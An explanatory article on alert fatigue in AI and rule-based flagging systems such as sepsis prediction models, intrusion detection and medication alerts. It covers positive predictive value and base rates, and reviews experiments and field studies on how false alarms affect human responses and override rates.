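# Alert fatigue and overridden alerts in AI flagging systems

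## What is an AI flagging system, and why are most of its alerts false?

An AI flagging system is software that scores a stream of cases and alerts a person when one looks dangerous. Hospitals use these systems to find patients who are developing sepsis, which is organ failure caused by infection, and companies use them to find intruders on their computer networks. A person decides how to respond to each alert, so the system helps only if that person reads the alerts and takes them seriously. This is hard to keep up because most alerts are false. People who get too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, may start to respond to them less well. This decline is usually called alert fatigue, and the danger is that people dismiss true alerts along with false ones.

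### From data to action

Every flagging system follows the same steps. Software takes in data about a case, turns them into a score or checks them against a rule, and raises an alert if the result is above a set threshold. A person then judges whether the alert is true and either acts on it or carries on.

A common hospital example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested its second version in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. This version adds up the outputs of many small decision trees that the developers fitted to the records of past patients. Every 15 minutes, it computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient in the emergency department or on the wards. When a score crosses the hospital's threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert. They may reassess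 the patient, order blood cultures or a lactate test, start antibiotics, or conclude that the patient does not have sepsis and take no further action.

In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks, the loop has more stages. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Detection tools monitor network traffic and individual machines, and a central platform called a security information and event management (SIEM) system collects and combines their reports. First-line analysts then sort the alerts and pass the worrying ones to a second tier for investigation. According to practitioner reports cited in the survey, a large SIEM takes in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. At that volume, even a rule that fires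 on a tiny fraction of events can produce enough alerts to fill an analyst's shift.

Alerts also differ in how much they interrupt. An interruptive alert is typically a pop-up window that a doctor has to close before continuing with an order. A passive alert is an icon, a flag or a score on a dashboard, which people see only if they look. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed prediction models in real use and found that pop-ups were the most common form. Some hospitals instead put high-risk patients on a worklist, page a response team, or attach the warning to a ready-made set of orders.

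A pop-up is hard to miss but interrupts the doctor's work, while a passive score saves the doctor time but may go unseen. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who said the alerts they failed to notice at all were mainly passive ones. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends letting only severe alerts interrupt.

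### Fixed rules and learned models

A fixed rule triggers an alert whenever its written condition is met, such as when a doctor orders two drugs that interact or a network message matches a known attack. A learned model calculates its score from patterns in past data. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes much the same distinction in network security between signature detection, which looks for attacks that someone has described in advance, and anomaly detection, which in its early forms learned what each user normally does and flagged anything unusual.

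The difference affects when to alert. The obvious time for a drug rule to alert is when the doctor enters the order. A learned model may update its estimate every five minutes and point to sepsis hours before the patient looks ill. Amusa and colleagues note that someone then has to decide when a changing probability should become an alert and what a clinician should do about it.

It also affects what "false" means. A sepsis model's alert is false if the patient never develops sepsis. A rule's alert can be correct and still useless. For example, it may warn of a real interaction between two drugs when the doctor already knows about it and is checking the patient's blood for that reason. In security, an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation is a benign trigger. Experts therefore usually have to judge case by case whether a rule's alert was appropriate, and a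 count of "true" alerts depends on their judgement.

### How to calculate the share of true alerts

Two numbers describe how well a system separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. A nurse looking at an alert already knows that the system flagged the case and wants to know how likely it is to be dangerous. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, measures this. The false-alarm share is 1 minus PPV.

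Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability around, gets from the first pair of numbers to PPV. It needs one more input, the prevalence or base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous. True alerts come from dangerous cases that the system flags, so they make up sensitivity × prevalence of all cases. False alerts come from harmless cases that it flags anyway, and these make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

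PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At the University of Michigan's hospital, one of the four health systems in the Epic validation, the model had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83, and sepsis prevalence was 4.1%. At those rates, 41 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis and 959 do not. The model flags about 25 of the 41 (60%) and about 163 of the 959 (17%).

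| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Therefore, 25 of the 188 alerts are correct, and about seven in eight are false. This gives a PPV of about 13%, the same figure Wong and colleagues report for Michigan.

Even so, a flagged patient is roughly three times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient, which may well justify a second look. Most alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by 23 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false alerts than there are true ones. If the model caught all 41 septic patients at the same specificity, PPV would rise only to 20%, whereas halving its error rate among patients without sepsis, from 17% to 8.5%, would raise PPV to 23% without catching any more cases. For true alerts to outnumber false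 ones at a sensitivity of 0.60, specificity would have to exceed 97.4%.

The absence of an alert looks far more reliable than an alert, partly because sepsis is rare. Of the 812 patients the model does not flag, 98% do not have sepsis. But 96% of all the patients do not have it either, so someone who never flagged anybody would be right almost as often. The model also misses 16 of the 41 patients who have sepsis.

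### Two different "false alarm rates"

In this literature, "false alarm rate" sometimes means the share of harmless cases that the system flags and sometimes the share of alerts that are false. In the Michigan example, the first is 17% and the second is 87%. A source could correctly quote either figure, so readers have to check which meaning it uses.

Security researchers mostly use the first meaning. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines it as the probability that a detector treats a non-intrusion as an attack. Weather researchers have used the second. *False alarms and close calls* gives the national false alarm rate for US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three in four warnings were not followed by a tornado. The same authors later published a correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), saying that they should have written "ratio". They also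 found that 10 of 26 articles using the terms in American Meteorological Society journals did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

Medical research is also inconsistent. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 systematic reviews on hospital alerts, lists both denominators under a single heading. Even Axelsson, who carefully defines the term in the first sense, uses the second a page later in the phrase "a 50% false alarm rate of a total 100 alarms". It is safest to check the denominator of any published figure. From here on, "false-alarm share" means the share of alerts that are false.

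### What happens when the event is rare

If sepsis were a hundred times rarer and the model stayed the same, 41 of every 100,000 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag about 25 of them, along with about 17,000 patients who do not have sepsis. PPV would fall from 13% to 0.14%, or one true alert in about 690. To bring PPV back to 13%, the model would have to reduce the share of patients without sepsis that it flags from 17% to about 0.16%, roughly the same hundredfold drop as in prevalence.

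This point is central to Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection, where the events of interest are even rarer. People tend to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson introduces it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

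For computer security, Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, whose logs collect 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions happen each day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are related to an attack. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 harmless records has a PPV of 66%. If it catches 70% of intrusions, PPV falls only to 58%. PPV depends much more on how often the detector flags harmless records. If it flags one in 1,000 of them, a specificity of 99.9%, PPV drops to about 2% even with perfect detection. If each block of ten records counts as one event, the security officer then gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones.

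Axelsson then compared this standard with published test results. Several detectors raised false alarms on harmless activity ten to a thousand times too often. By the same arithmetic, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be true. The best signature-based detectors came close to meeting the standard, though Axelsson left open whether they would do so outside the tests.

This argument rests on rough assumptions. Axelsson had no good count of real intrusions and settled on two a day because it did not seem unreasonable. He also chose ten records as the unit for convenience, as he acknowledges. The choice of unit affects the results, and the Michigan example counts each hospital stay once, although the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes. Different assumptions would change the percentages, but most alerts would still be false unless attacks became common.

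Later evidence fits the prediction. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. The figure comes from a single site, and some of the other alerts may have been benign triggers rather than errors. Still, the base-rate problem remained after more than 20 years of improvements in detection methods.

Axelsson also argued that if the PPV was low, the security officer would learn to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to check them all. This psychological claim does not follow from Bayes' rule. Axelsson knew of no experiments testing it in intrusion detection and relied on research from power stations, mills and ships.

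### Overrides and alert fatigue

An override is a decision to dismiss an alert or to continue without doing what it recommends. Ray and colleagues count non-response and partial response as overrides, along with clicking "dismiss". Overrides of pop-ups are easy to record because the doctor has to press something, while passive alerts leave less of a record. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, the alerts were passive and the software didn't collect reasons for overrides, so in a few cases the reviewers could not tell from the medical record whether the doctor had responded well.

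An appropriate override is one that expert reviewers judge correct for that case, and when PPV is low, most overrides ought to be appropriate. A clinician with perfect judgement would override 163 of the 188 Michigan alerts, a rate of 87%, without being inattentive. The passive medication alerts were worse than the sepsis model's, with the reviewers finding only 7.3% of them clinically appropriate. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* describes an override as "not a direct synonym for fatigue" and gives some ordinary reasons for one, such as a duplicate message, bad timing, or an exception the nurse already knew about.

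Under the common definition, which PSNet's primer gives, alert fatigue occurs when busy workers become desensitised to safety alerts and so ignore them or fail to respond properly. The supposed cause is alert burden, meaning the number of alerts a person receives in a given time and the work each one requires. The primer cites a study of primary care at the US Department of Veterans Affairs in which clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day. How to measure this fatigue is disputed, and Ray and colleagues found a working definition of it in only one of the 22 reviews they examined.

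### Does evidence about rules apply to learned models?

Most of the older research on overrides concerns rule-based medication alerts, so a hospital about to install a learned model has to decide how much of it applies. The arithmetic of PPV applies in full, because it doesn't depend on how the software produces its score. The findings about people should carry over if the new alerts look similar to the old ones, are true about as often and take about as much effort to check, since a doctor tired of irrelevant alerts is unlikely to care what kind of software produced them.

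An override rate measured on one alert system is a poor guide to the rate on another. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) followed a machine-learning system called MedGuard for a year in the outpatient clinics of a Taiwanese hospital. MedGuard had learned from 1.3 billion past prescriptions which drugs go with which diagnoses, and it alerted the doctor when a drug had no matching diagnosis on file. It flagged 2.28% of 438,558 prescriptions, and the 44 physicians accepted a recommendation in 56.55% of those cases. They refused the rest, about 43%, which is just below the 46.2% to 96.2% range of override rates in a systematic review the study cites.

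The study doesn't show that learning alone explains how often doctors accepted MedGuard's alerts. Doctors could accept an alert just by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier than changing a treatment. The study had no comparison group, and some of its authors work for the company that makes MedGuard. During the year, acceptance also fell from 72% to 51% and then levelled off. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could a change in who was using the system, because the hospital kept adding departments and acceptance ranged from 0% in rheumatology to 97% in ophthalmology.

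Newton and colleagues raise the opposite worry about learned models. They suggest that busy doctors might accept AI-based alerts automatically because such alerts have a high PPV. Their interviewees, as far as they knew, had met only rule-based alerts. Some AI-based alerts may have a high PPV, but the Epic model, which is also learned, had a PPV of 13% at Michigan. For a system like that, the old research on irrelevant pop-ups is probably the better guide.

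## Do frequent false alarms make people respond less?

Frequent false alarms often make people respond less, but much depends on the task. In laboratory experiments, people who cannot check whether an alarm is true ignore many alarms once half or more of them are false. People who can check quickly mostly do so, even when nine in ten alarms are false, so they lose time rather than miss dangers. Some of them start ignoring alarms when they have more other work to do. There are fewer field studies, and their results conflict.

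In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less to an alarm because earlier alarms were false. Axelsson expected security officers to show this effect. False alarms can also do harm in other ways, and some experiments measured those harms instead.

### Responding as often as alarms are true

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* appeared in 1984, studied false alarms by threatening people with electric shocks. In one set-up, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Breznitz examined how false alarms affected people's fear and whether they took protective action, and tried to separate the two effects. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, so the next experiment used instructions to control when people decided.

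For a nurse or security analyst, the danger is to someone else, alarms come many times a shift, and there is other work to do. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment closer to these conditions. In it, 138 students did a demanding task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as they expected alarms to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all alarms or to none.

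Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 30% of alarms are true. A person who ignores them all makes the right decision 70% of the time. A person who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) and still misses 70% of the true alarms. Responding to every alarm is best if a missed danger is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless response, and ignoring them all is best if it is less.

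Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarms and looked at each person separately. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected about six containers of the finished product a minute. A red light meant the system had judged a container faulty, and the student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass.

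The alarm system had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6. The experimenters varied only the share of faulty containers, from about 5% in one group to about 80% in another. By Bayes' rule, this raises the share of alarms that are correct (the PPV) from 0.1 to 0.9. Students practised on 100 containers and heard a buzzer after each wrong decision. The experimenters then told them exactly how often the system was right.

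By the second half of the session, students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 responded to about 16% of them, while students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9 responded to nearly all. At the lower PPVs, the average response rates resembled probability matching, but individual students varied widely. Of the 35 students in the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

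Ignoring almost every alarm was a sensible choice for the students who did it. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so students with a PPV below 0.5 could not expect to score higher any other way. Ignoring alarms also left more time for arithmetic, and these three groups completed more orders than the two with a higher PPV. But they let through almost every faulty container that the system had caught, which would be dangerous in a plant where one of those containers could hurt somebody.

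People also respond more slowly when PPV is low. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, varied the PPV of a warning and timed the responses. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, most people responded quickly when the PPV was 0.39 or more, but clearly more slowly when it was 0.25.

### What changes when people can check an alarm

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new students check whether an alarm was true by opening an always accurate heat image of the container. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do any arithmetic.

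Students whose alarms had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.1 checked almost every alarm, though nine out of ten were false. The experimenters had expected them to ignore the alarms, and had expected the most checking at a PPV of 0.5, where it is hardest to guess whether an alarm is true. Only two of the 32 students in the two groups with the lowest PPVs ignored more than half of the alarms by the second half of the session, and nobody ignored 90%.

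As a result, students made the right decision most often when the alarms were least reliable. They were right on 98% of alarms when the PPV was 0.1 but on only 82% when it was 0.7, because with the more reliable system they often skipped the check and did what the alarm suggested. Checking took time, however, and students in the groups with a PPV of 0.5 or less completed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

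The students checked much more when the PPV was 0.1 than when it was 0.9, so avoiding uncertainty doesn't fully explain their behavior. Ignoring every alarm at 0.1 is wrong 10% of the time, as is obeying every alarm at 0.9, and either mistake lost them two points. They seem to have minded passing a faulty container more than reworking a good one, and the story about a chemical plant may have encouraged this. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people find it easier to forgive themselves for following a system than for overruling it.

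A third experiment, with 60 students, lengthened the check to about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less, but only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the fourth, another 60 students had the shorter check but also a third task, exchanging coolant between tanks. The extra task reduced checking more than the longer check had. With a PPV of 0.1, students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. With a PPV of 0.3, checking was still the most common response.

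So people will put up with a great many false alarms if they can check each one quickly and have time to do it. It is less clear how long they will keep doing so. The main part of the second experiment lasted under half an hour, and students earned a bonus for doing well. An experiment that short cannot show how someone would respond after a year of checking false alarms every day.

### Compliance and reliance

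People can respond to an alarm system in two ways. Compliance is acting when the system alerts, and reliance is not acting or checking when it is silent. Meyer (2001) arrived at this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, from an experiment in which students used a warning light to help them sort items in a simulated production task. The students only partly adjusted to how informative the light was, and kept responding to it even when it carried no information. They found it especially hard to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer later developed the distinction into a general account of how people respond to warnings.

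In the simplest version of this account, false alarms reduce compliance and missed dangers reduce reliance. If that is right, a system with many false alarms still saves people work while it is silent. If false alarms also reduce reliance, people keep checking the raw data between alarms, and the system saves them much less work.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and had to press a key if the gauge went out of range. This happened in 40 of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect alarm. In the third group, the alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, a PPV of 56%. In the fourth, the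 alarm never sounded falsely but caught only eight of the 40 failures. The experimenters told students which kind of mistake to expect.

False alarms reduced compliance. Students in the false-alarm group took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for students with the perfect alarm and 0.9 seconds for students who had to spot the same failures without an alarm. The false-alarm group still responded to 93% of true alarms. Dixon and colleagues think these students were slow because they were checking the alarms against the gauge before pressing the key, rather than ignoring them.

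False alarms also reduced reliance. Even before any alarm sounded, students in the false-alarm group controlled the joystick worse than those with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. Missed failures, by contrast, did not slow responses when alarms sounded. Each group had about eight students, so the size of these effects is uncertain, and so is the explanation. False alarms may have lowered trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses, or the extra sounds may just have been distracting.

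Manzey and colleagues did not find this spillover. In their first experiment, everyone relied on the system's silence in the three groups where it was right at least 86% of the time, although the number of false alarms differed greatly between the groups. Perceived risk may explain the disagreement. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer found that when the risk seemed high, people using a system prone to false alarms checked more after both alarms and silence. With a system prone to misses, they checked often only after silence.

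Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage performance more than misses do, but that should not persuade a hospital to accept more misses. Students in the fourth group caught about 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, because they knew to expect misses and had only one gauge to watch. A nurse with several patients cannot watch all their vital signs in the same way.

### Do false alarms make security analysts worse at their job?

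In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) studied the question in computer security. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mostly from two computing courses, and analysed the results of 51. Each volunteer played a junior analyst who had to decide which alerts to escalate to a senior colleague.

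All the alerts concerned "impossible travel", where somebody logs in to one account from two cities without enough time to travel between them. This can mean that an attacker has the password, but it can also have a legitimate explanation, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. Most of the false alarms were therefore benign triggers. For each alert, the volunteers saw the two cities, the time between logins, the number of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the estimated chance that the user had a VPN. They could also consult a playbook with typical travel times and advice.

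Each volunteer judged 50 alerts. For one group, 25 of the alerts (50%) were false alarms, and for the other group, 43 (86%) were. The experimenters did not tell the volunteers how reliable the alerts were or whether their decisions were right.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| True alerts escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Precision, median | 0.80 | 0.33 |
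| All decisions correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Total time, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alerts they escalated (p = 0.098), but this is only weak evidence that false alarms do no harm. The means differed by nine percentage points, and each volunteer in the second group saw only seven true alerts, so one miss lowered a volunteer's score by 14 points.

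Precision, the share of escalated alerts that were true (the PPV of the volunteers' own decisions), fell sharply from the first group to the second. Layman and Roden suggest that a false-alarm share of 50% would make analysts considerably more accurate. But a fall of about this size follows from Bayes' rule even if both groups judged equally well. The reported averages imply that the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of false alarms and the second about 23%. If the first group had applied the same judgement to the second group's alerts, they would have escalated about 5.5 of the seven true alerts and 12 of the 43 false ones, for a precision of 0.31. The fall therefore doesn't show that the second group was worse at telling attacks from harmless logins, although two in three escalated alerts would still waste the senior analyst's time.

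The second group also took about 40% longer per alert (21 seconds compared with 16). They may have seen too few true alerts to learn what an attack looked like, and so had to think harder about each case. The difference could also arise because the two groups contained different kinds of people. Roden's (2019) master's thesis on the same experiment, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, reports that one class of 20 students was mistakenly put into the 50% group. Volunteers who had signed up outside class took longer on average, and most of them were in the second group.

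The thesis also gives a different result for detection. It counts only two of the second group's 50 alerts as true, and the group caught 98% of those, compared with 84% in the first group. The later paper counts seven as true, which lowers the second group's average to 69%. Whether false alarms seemed to help or hurt detection therefore depended on how the researchers classified a few doubtful alerts. Roden and Layman (2020), who describe the alerts and the software in *Cry Wolf*, found that some alerts misled even people who did well overall.

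The experiment was also limited because it gave people little opportunity to ignore alerts. The volunteers had to make a decision on every alert, had no other task, and finished within an hour. Most had little or no security experience. The results provide some evidence of how well people judge alerts once they look at them, but not of whether a tired analyst would look at them.

### When true cases are rare

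In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people missed a larger share of email attacks when attacks were rarer. In simulated office work, participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Accuracy fell increasingly fast as attacks became rarer, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails.

According to Roden, 30 participants were split into three groups, and each participant first had to spot at least eight of the ten attacks in a set of 20 training emails, so they knew roughly what an attack looked like. But each person in the 1% group saw only three attacks, so the estimate for this group, the most interesting case, is based on few attacks.

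This result is an example of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. It differs from the cry-wolf effect because the participants were reading ordinary emails, not responding to alarms that had misled them before. Even someone who fully trusts a flagging system could miss a true alert because true alerts are rare.

The two security experiments may not contradict each other. In Layman and Roden's harder condition, 14% of alerts were true, which is closer to Sawyer and Hancock's 20% than to their 1%. Layman and Roden suggest that detection may suffer only when true alerts are very rare. If so, their results are reassuring about a system like the Epic model, which had a PPV of 13% at Michigan, but not about an operations centre where one alert in 10,000 is linked to an attack.

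Sawyer and Hancock warn of a "prevalence paradox" in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. This applies to software that blocks attacks before anyone sees them. A flagging system can have the opposite effect on people who review only flagged cases, because dangerous cases are more common among these than in the original stream.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

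Air traffic controllers have worked with imperfect alarms for decades. One of these, the conflict alert, warns a controller that two aircraft may get too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar tracks from around 497 real-world alerts. They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how quickly.

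Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. At facilities where a larger share were false, air traffic controllers did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them later, and aircraft did not lose their safe separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. This is good evidence that experts can tolerate false alarms when they can follow the danger themselves, as controllers can on radar. It is weaker evidence for settings where only 10% of alerts are true, or where a doctor had no suspicion of sepsis until the alert appeared.

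Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and measured how long they took to respond to alarms from bedside monitors. Nurses responded more slowly when the patient's monitor had sounded many non-actionable alarms (ones that called for no treatment or advice) in the previous two hours.

This study is closer to alert fatigue in practice than any of the student experiments, but it does not establish why the nurses responded more slowly. The alarms may have worn them down, or they may have reasonably concluded that this patient's monitor was oversensitive. A busy shift could also cause both more alarms and slower responses. The researchers only observed the alarms as they occurred, but an experiment that randomly varied the number of alarms could separate these explanations.

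Research on weather warnings is just as divided, and Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021) summarise studies on both sides in *Socio-meteorology*. Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm share. Jauernic and van den Broeke surveyed 640 students and found that the odds of taking shelter fell by nearly 1% for each percentage-point increase in the students' estimate of the false-alarm share. But LeClerc and Joslyn found only a small effect when they had participants decide when to treat icy roads. They therefore saw no evidence that reducing false alarms would make people comply much more. Lim and colleagues found no link between the actual false-alarm share and the precautions people took, and people who believed that more warnings were false took more precautions.

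These studies measure different things. Trainor and colleagues found that the actual share of false warnings in an area did not predict residents' estimates of it, and that people disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. People's responses were related to the actual share but not to the perceived share. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people keep count of false alarms and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

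### Four reasons people may respond less

At least four mechanisms could produce these results, and more than one may be at work in the same person. They make different predictions.

| Mechanism | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Responses get slower or rarer as false alarms accumulate, and recover after true ones. People may also stop relying on the system's silence. |
| Probability matching | People respond about as often as they expect alarms to be true. Their behaviour changes as soon as that expectation does. |
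| Rarity of true cases | People misjudge more true cases even if they examine every one and trust the system. |
| Workload | People respond less when they have other tasks, even if the false-alarm share stays the same. |

Many experiments cannot separate the first three, because they raise the false-alarm share by making true cases rarer. Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem by having failures occur in half of the trials in every group, so rarity cannot explain why students who received false alarms responded more slowly. Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment is evidence that rarity has an effect even without false alarms. The best evidence for workload is the fourth experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where people rarely ignored alarms when they could check them quickly, but began ignoring them again when given an extra task.

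Distrust and probability matching are harder to tell apart. In the first chemical plant experiment, students knew the exact odds before the main task began, so they could decide that most alarms were not worth a response without gradually losing trust in the system. Many cry-wolf effects could likewise come from people calculating how to spend their time rather than from distrust. If so, telling staff to trust the alarms more would address the wrong problem.

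The most important feature of the task is whether a person can easily check an alarm and get a clear answer. Manzey and colleagues advise against leaving the decision to the individual when no check is available and misses are much worse than false alarms. They recommend requiring everyone to respond to every alarm, as airlines do for collision-avoidance alerts in the cockpit. This works only where responding many times would take few resources and do little harm. For example, few hospitals would want to give antibiotics to every patient a sepsis model flags.

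How people respond to false alarms also depends on their other work and on what they know before the alarm sounds. A controller who has already seen two aircraft converging loses little from a false alert, but someone who relies on the alarm to notice the danger has to find time to investigate. Wiczorek and Meyer found that how much people check also depends on how serious they think a mistake would be.

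Real flagging systems seldom offer an eight-second check that is always right. A doctor can glance at a patient's chart after a sepsis alert, but blood tests take longer and may be inconclusive. A security analyst can often investigate an alert thoroughly, but has others waiting. The laboratory evidence suggests that both are more likely than the students to dismiss an alert without checking it. Override records can be used to measure how often this happens only if they also show what the person looked at first.

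## How often do clinicians override medication alerts, and is it fatigue?

Clinicians override most medication alerts, and in some hospitals nearly all of them. When experts review these overrides, they usually agree with more than half, though the share varies greatly by type of alert. A high override rate alone is therefore not a sign of fatigue. Two large studies found that clinicians respond less when they get more alerts, but neither had experts judge whether the alerts clinicians passed over deserved a response.

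### How many alerts do clinicians override?

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of software that checks drug orders as clinicians enter them. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026) cites a 2006 review of 17 publications that found a similar range, 49% to 96%.

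*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of only one kind of alert, the warning that two drugs interact. Of these, 25 reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the warnings. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). That interval is for the average across studies. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the pooled rate does not reliably predict the rate at any one hospital.

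Many of these figures come from computer logs, but direct observation gives similar results. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

### Why do the rates differ so much?

Part of the answer is the type of alert. These are the ranges that Poly and colleagues give:

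| Subject of the alert | Override rate | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The choice of which alerts to count can therefore change a hospital's override rate substantially. The lowest overall rate, 46.2%, comes from a study of hospital inpatients. In the review's breakdown, clinicians in that study overrode 51.9% of duplicate-drug alerts, 68.2% of interaction alerts and 81.9% of allergy alerts. Becker's Hospital Review reported a rate of 73.3% for those three types together. The overall rate may be lower because it includes other types of alerts that clinicians accepted more often.

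Override rates also vary by setting. In one of the 23 studies, emergency department staff overrode 94% of interaction alerts, compared with 57% for staff on the general wards.

The software also affects how often clinicians override alerts. In May 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its home-grown record system with a commercial one, losing years of work spent removing unhelpful alerts. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and override rates for some types rose as well. The old system showed alerts while the clinician was choosing a drug, but the new one showed them when the clinician signed the order, after the decision had been made.

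Researchers also differ in how they count overrides. Suppose a doctor sees a warning that two heart drugs, amiodarone and digoxin, interact. The doctor keeps both but orders a blood test to check the digoxin level. The log records an override, and a study that counts only prescription changes as success would classify the alert as a failure, even though it may have prompted the test.

### Were the overrides right?

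Reviewers judge an override by reading the patient's record and applying written criteria for that type of alert. They usually base the criteria on guidelines and clinical experience, and revise them until they agree. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), overriding an allergy alert counted as inappropriate if the patient really had the recorded allergy, the reaction involved the immune system, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and nobody was desensitising the patient to it. Overriding a kidney alert counted as inappropriate if the patient had poor kidney function and the prescriber had not adjusted the dose.

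In one of the largest studies in the review by Poly and colleagues, clinicians placed about two million outpatient medication orders, which set off 157,483 alerts. They overrode 52.6% of the alerts. The researchers reviewed 600 of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate. The share judged appropriate was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for kidney alerts, which is below the review's range for kidney alerts.

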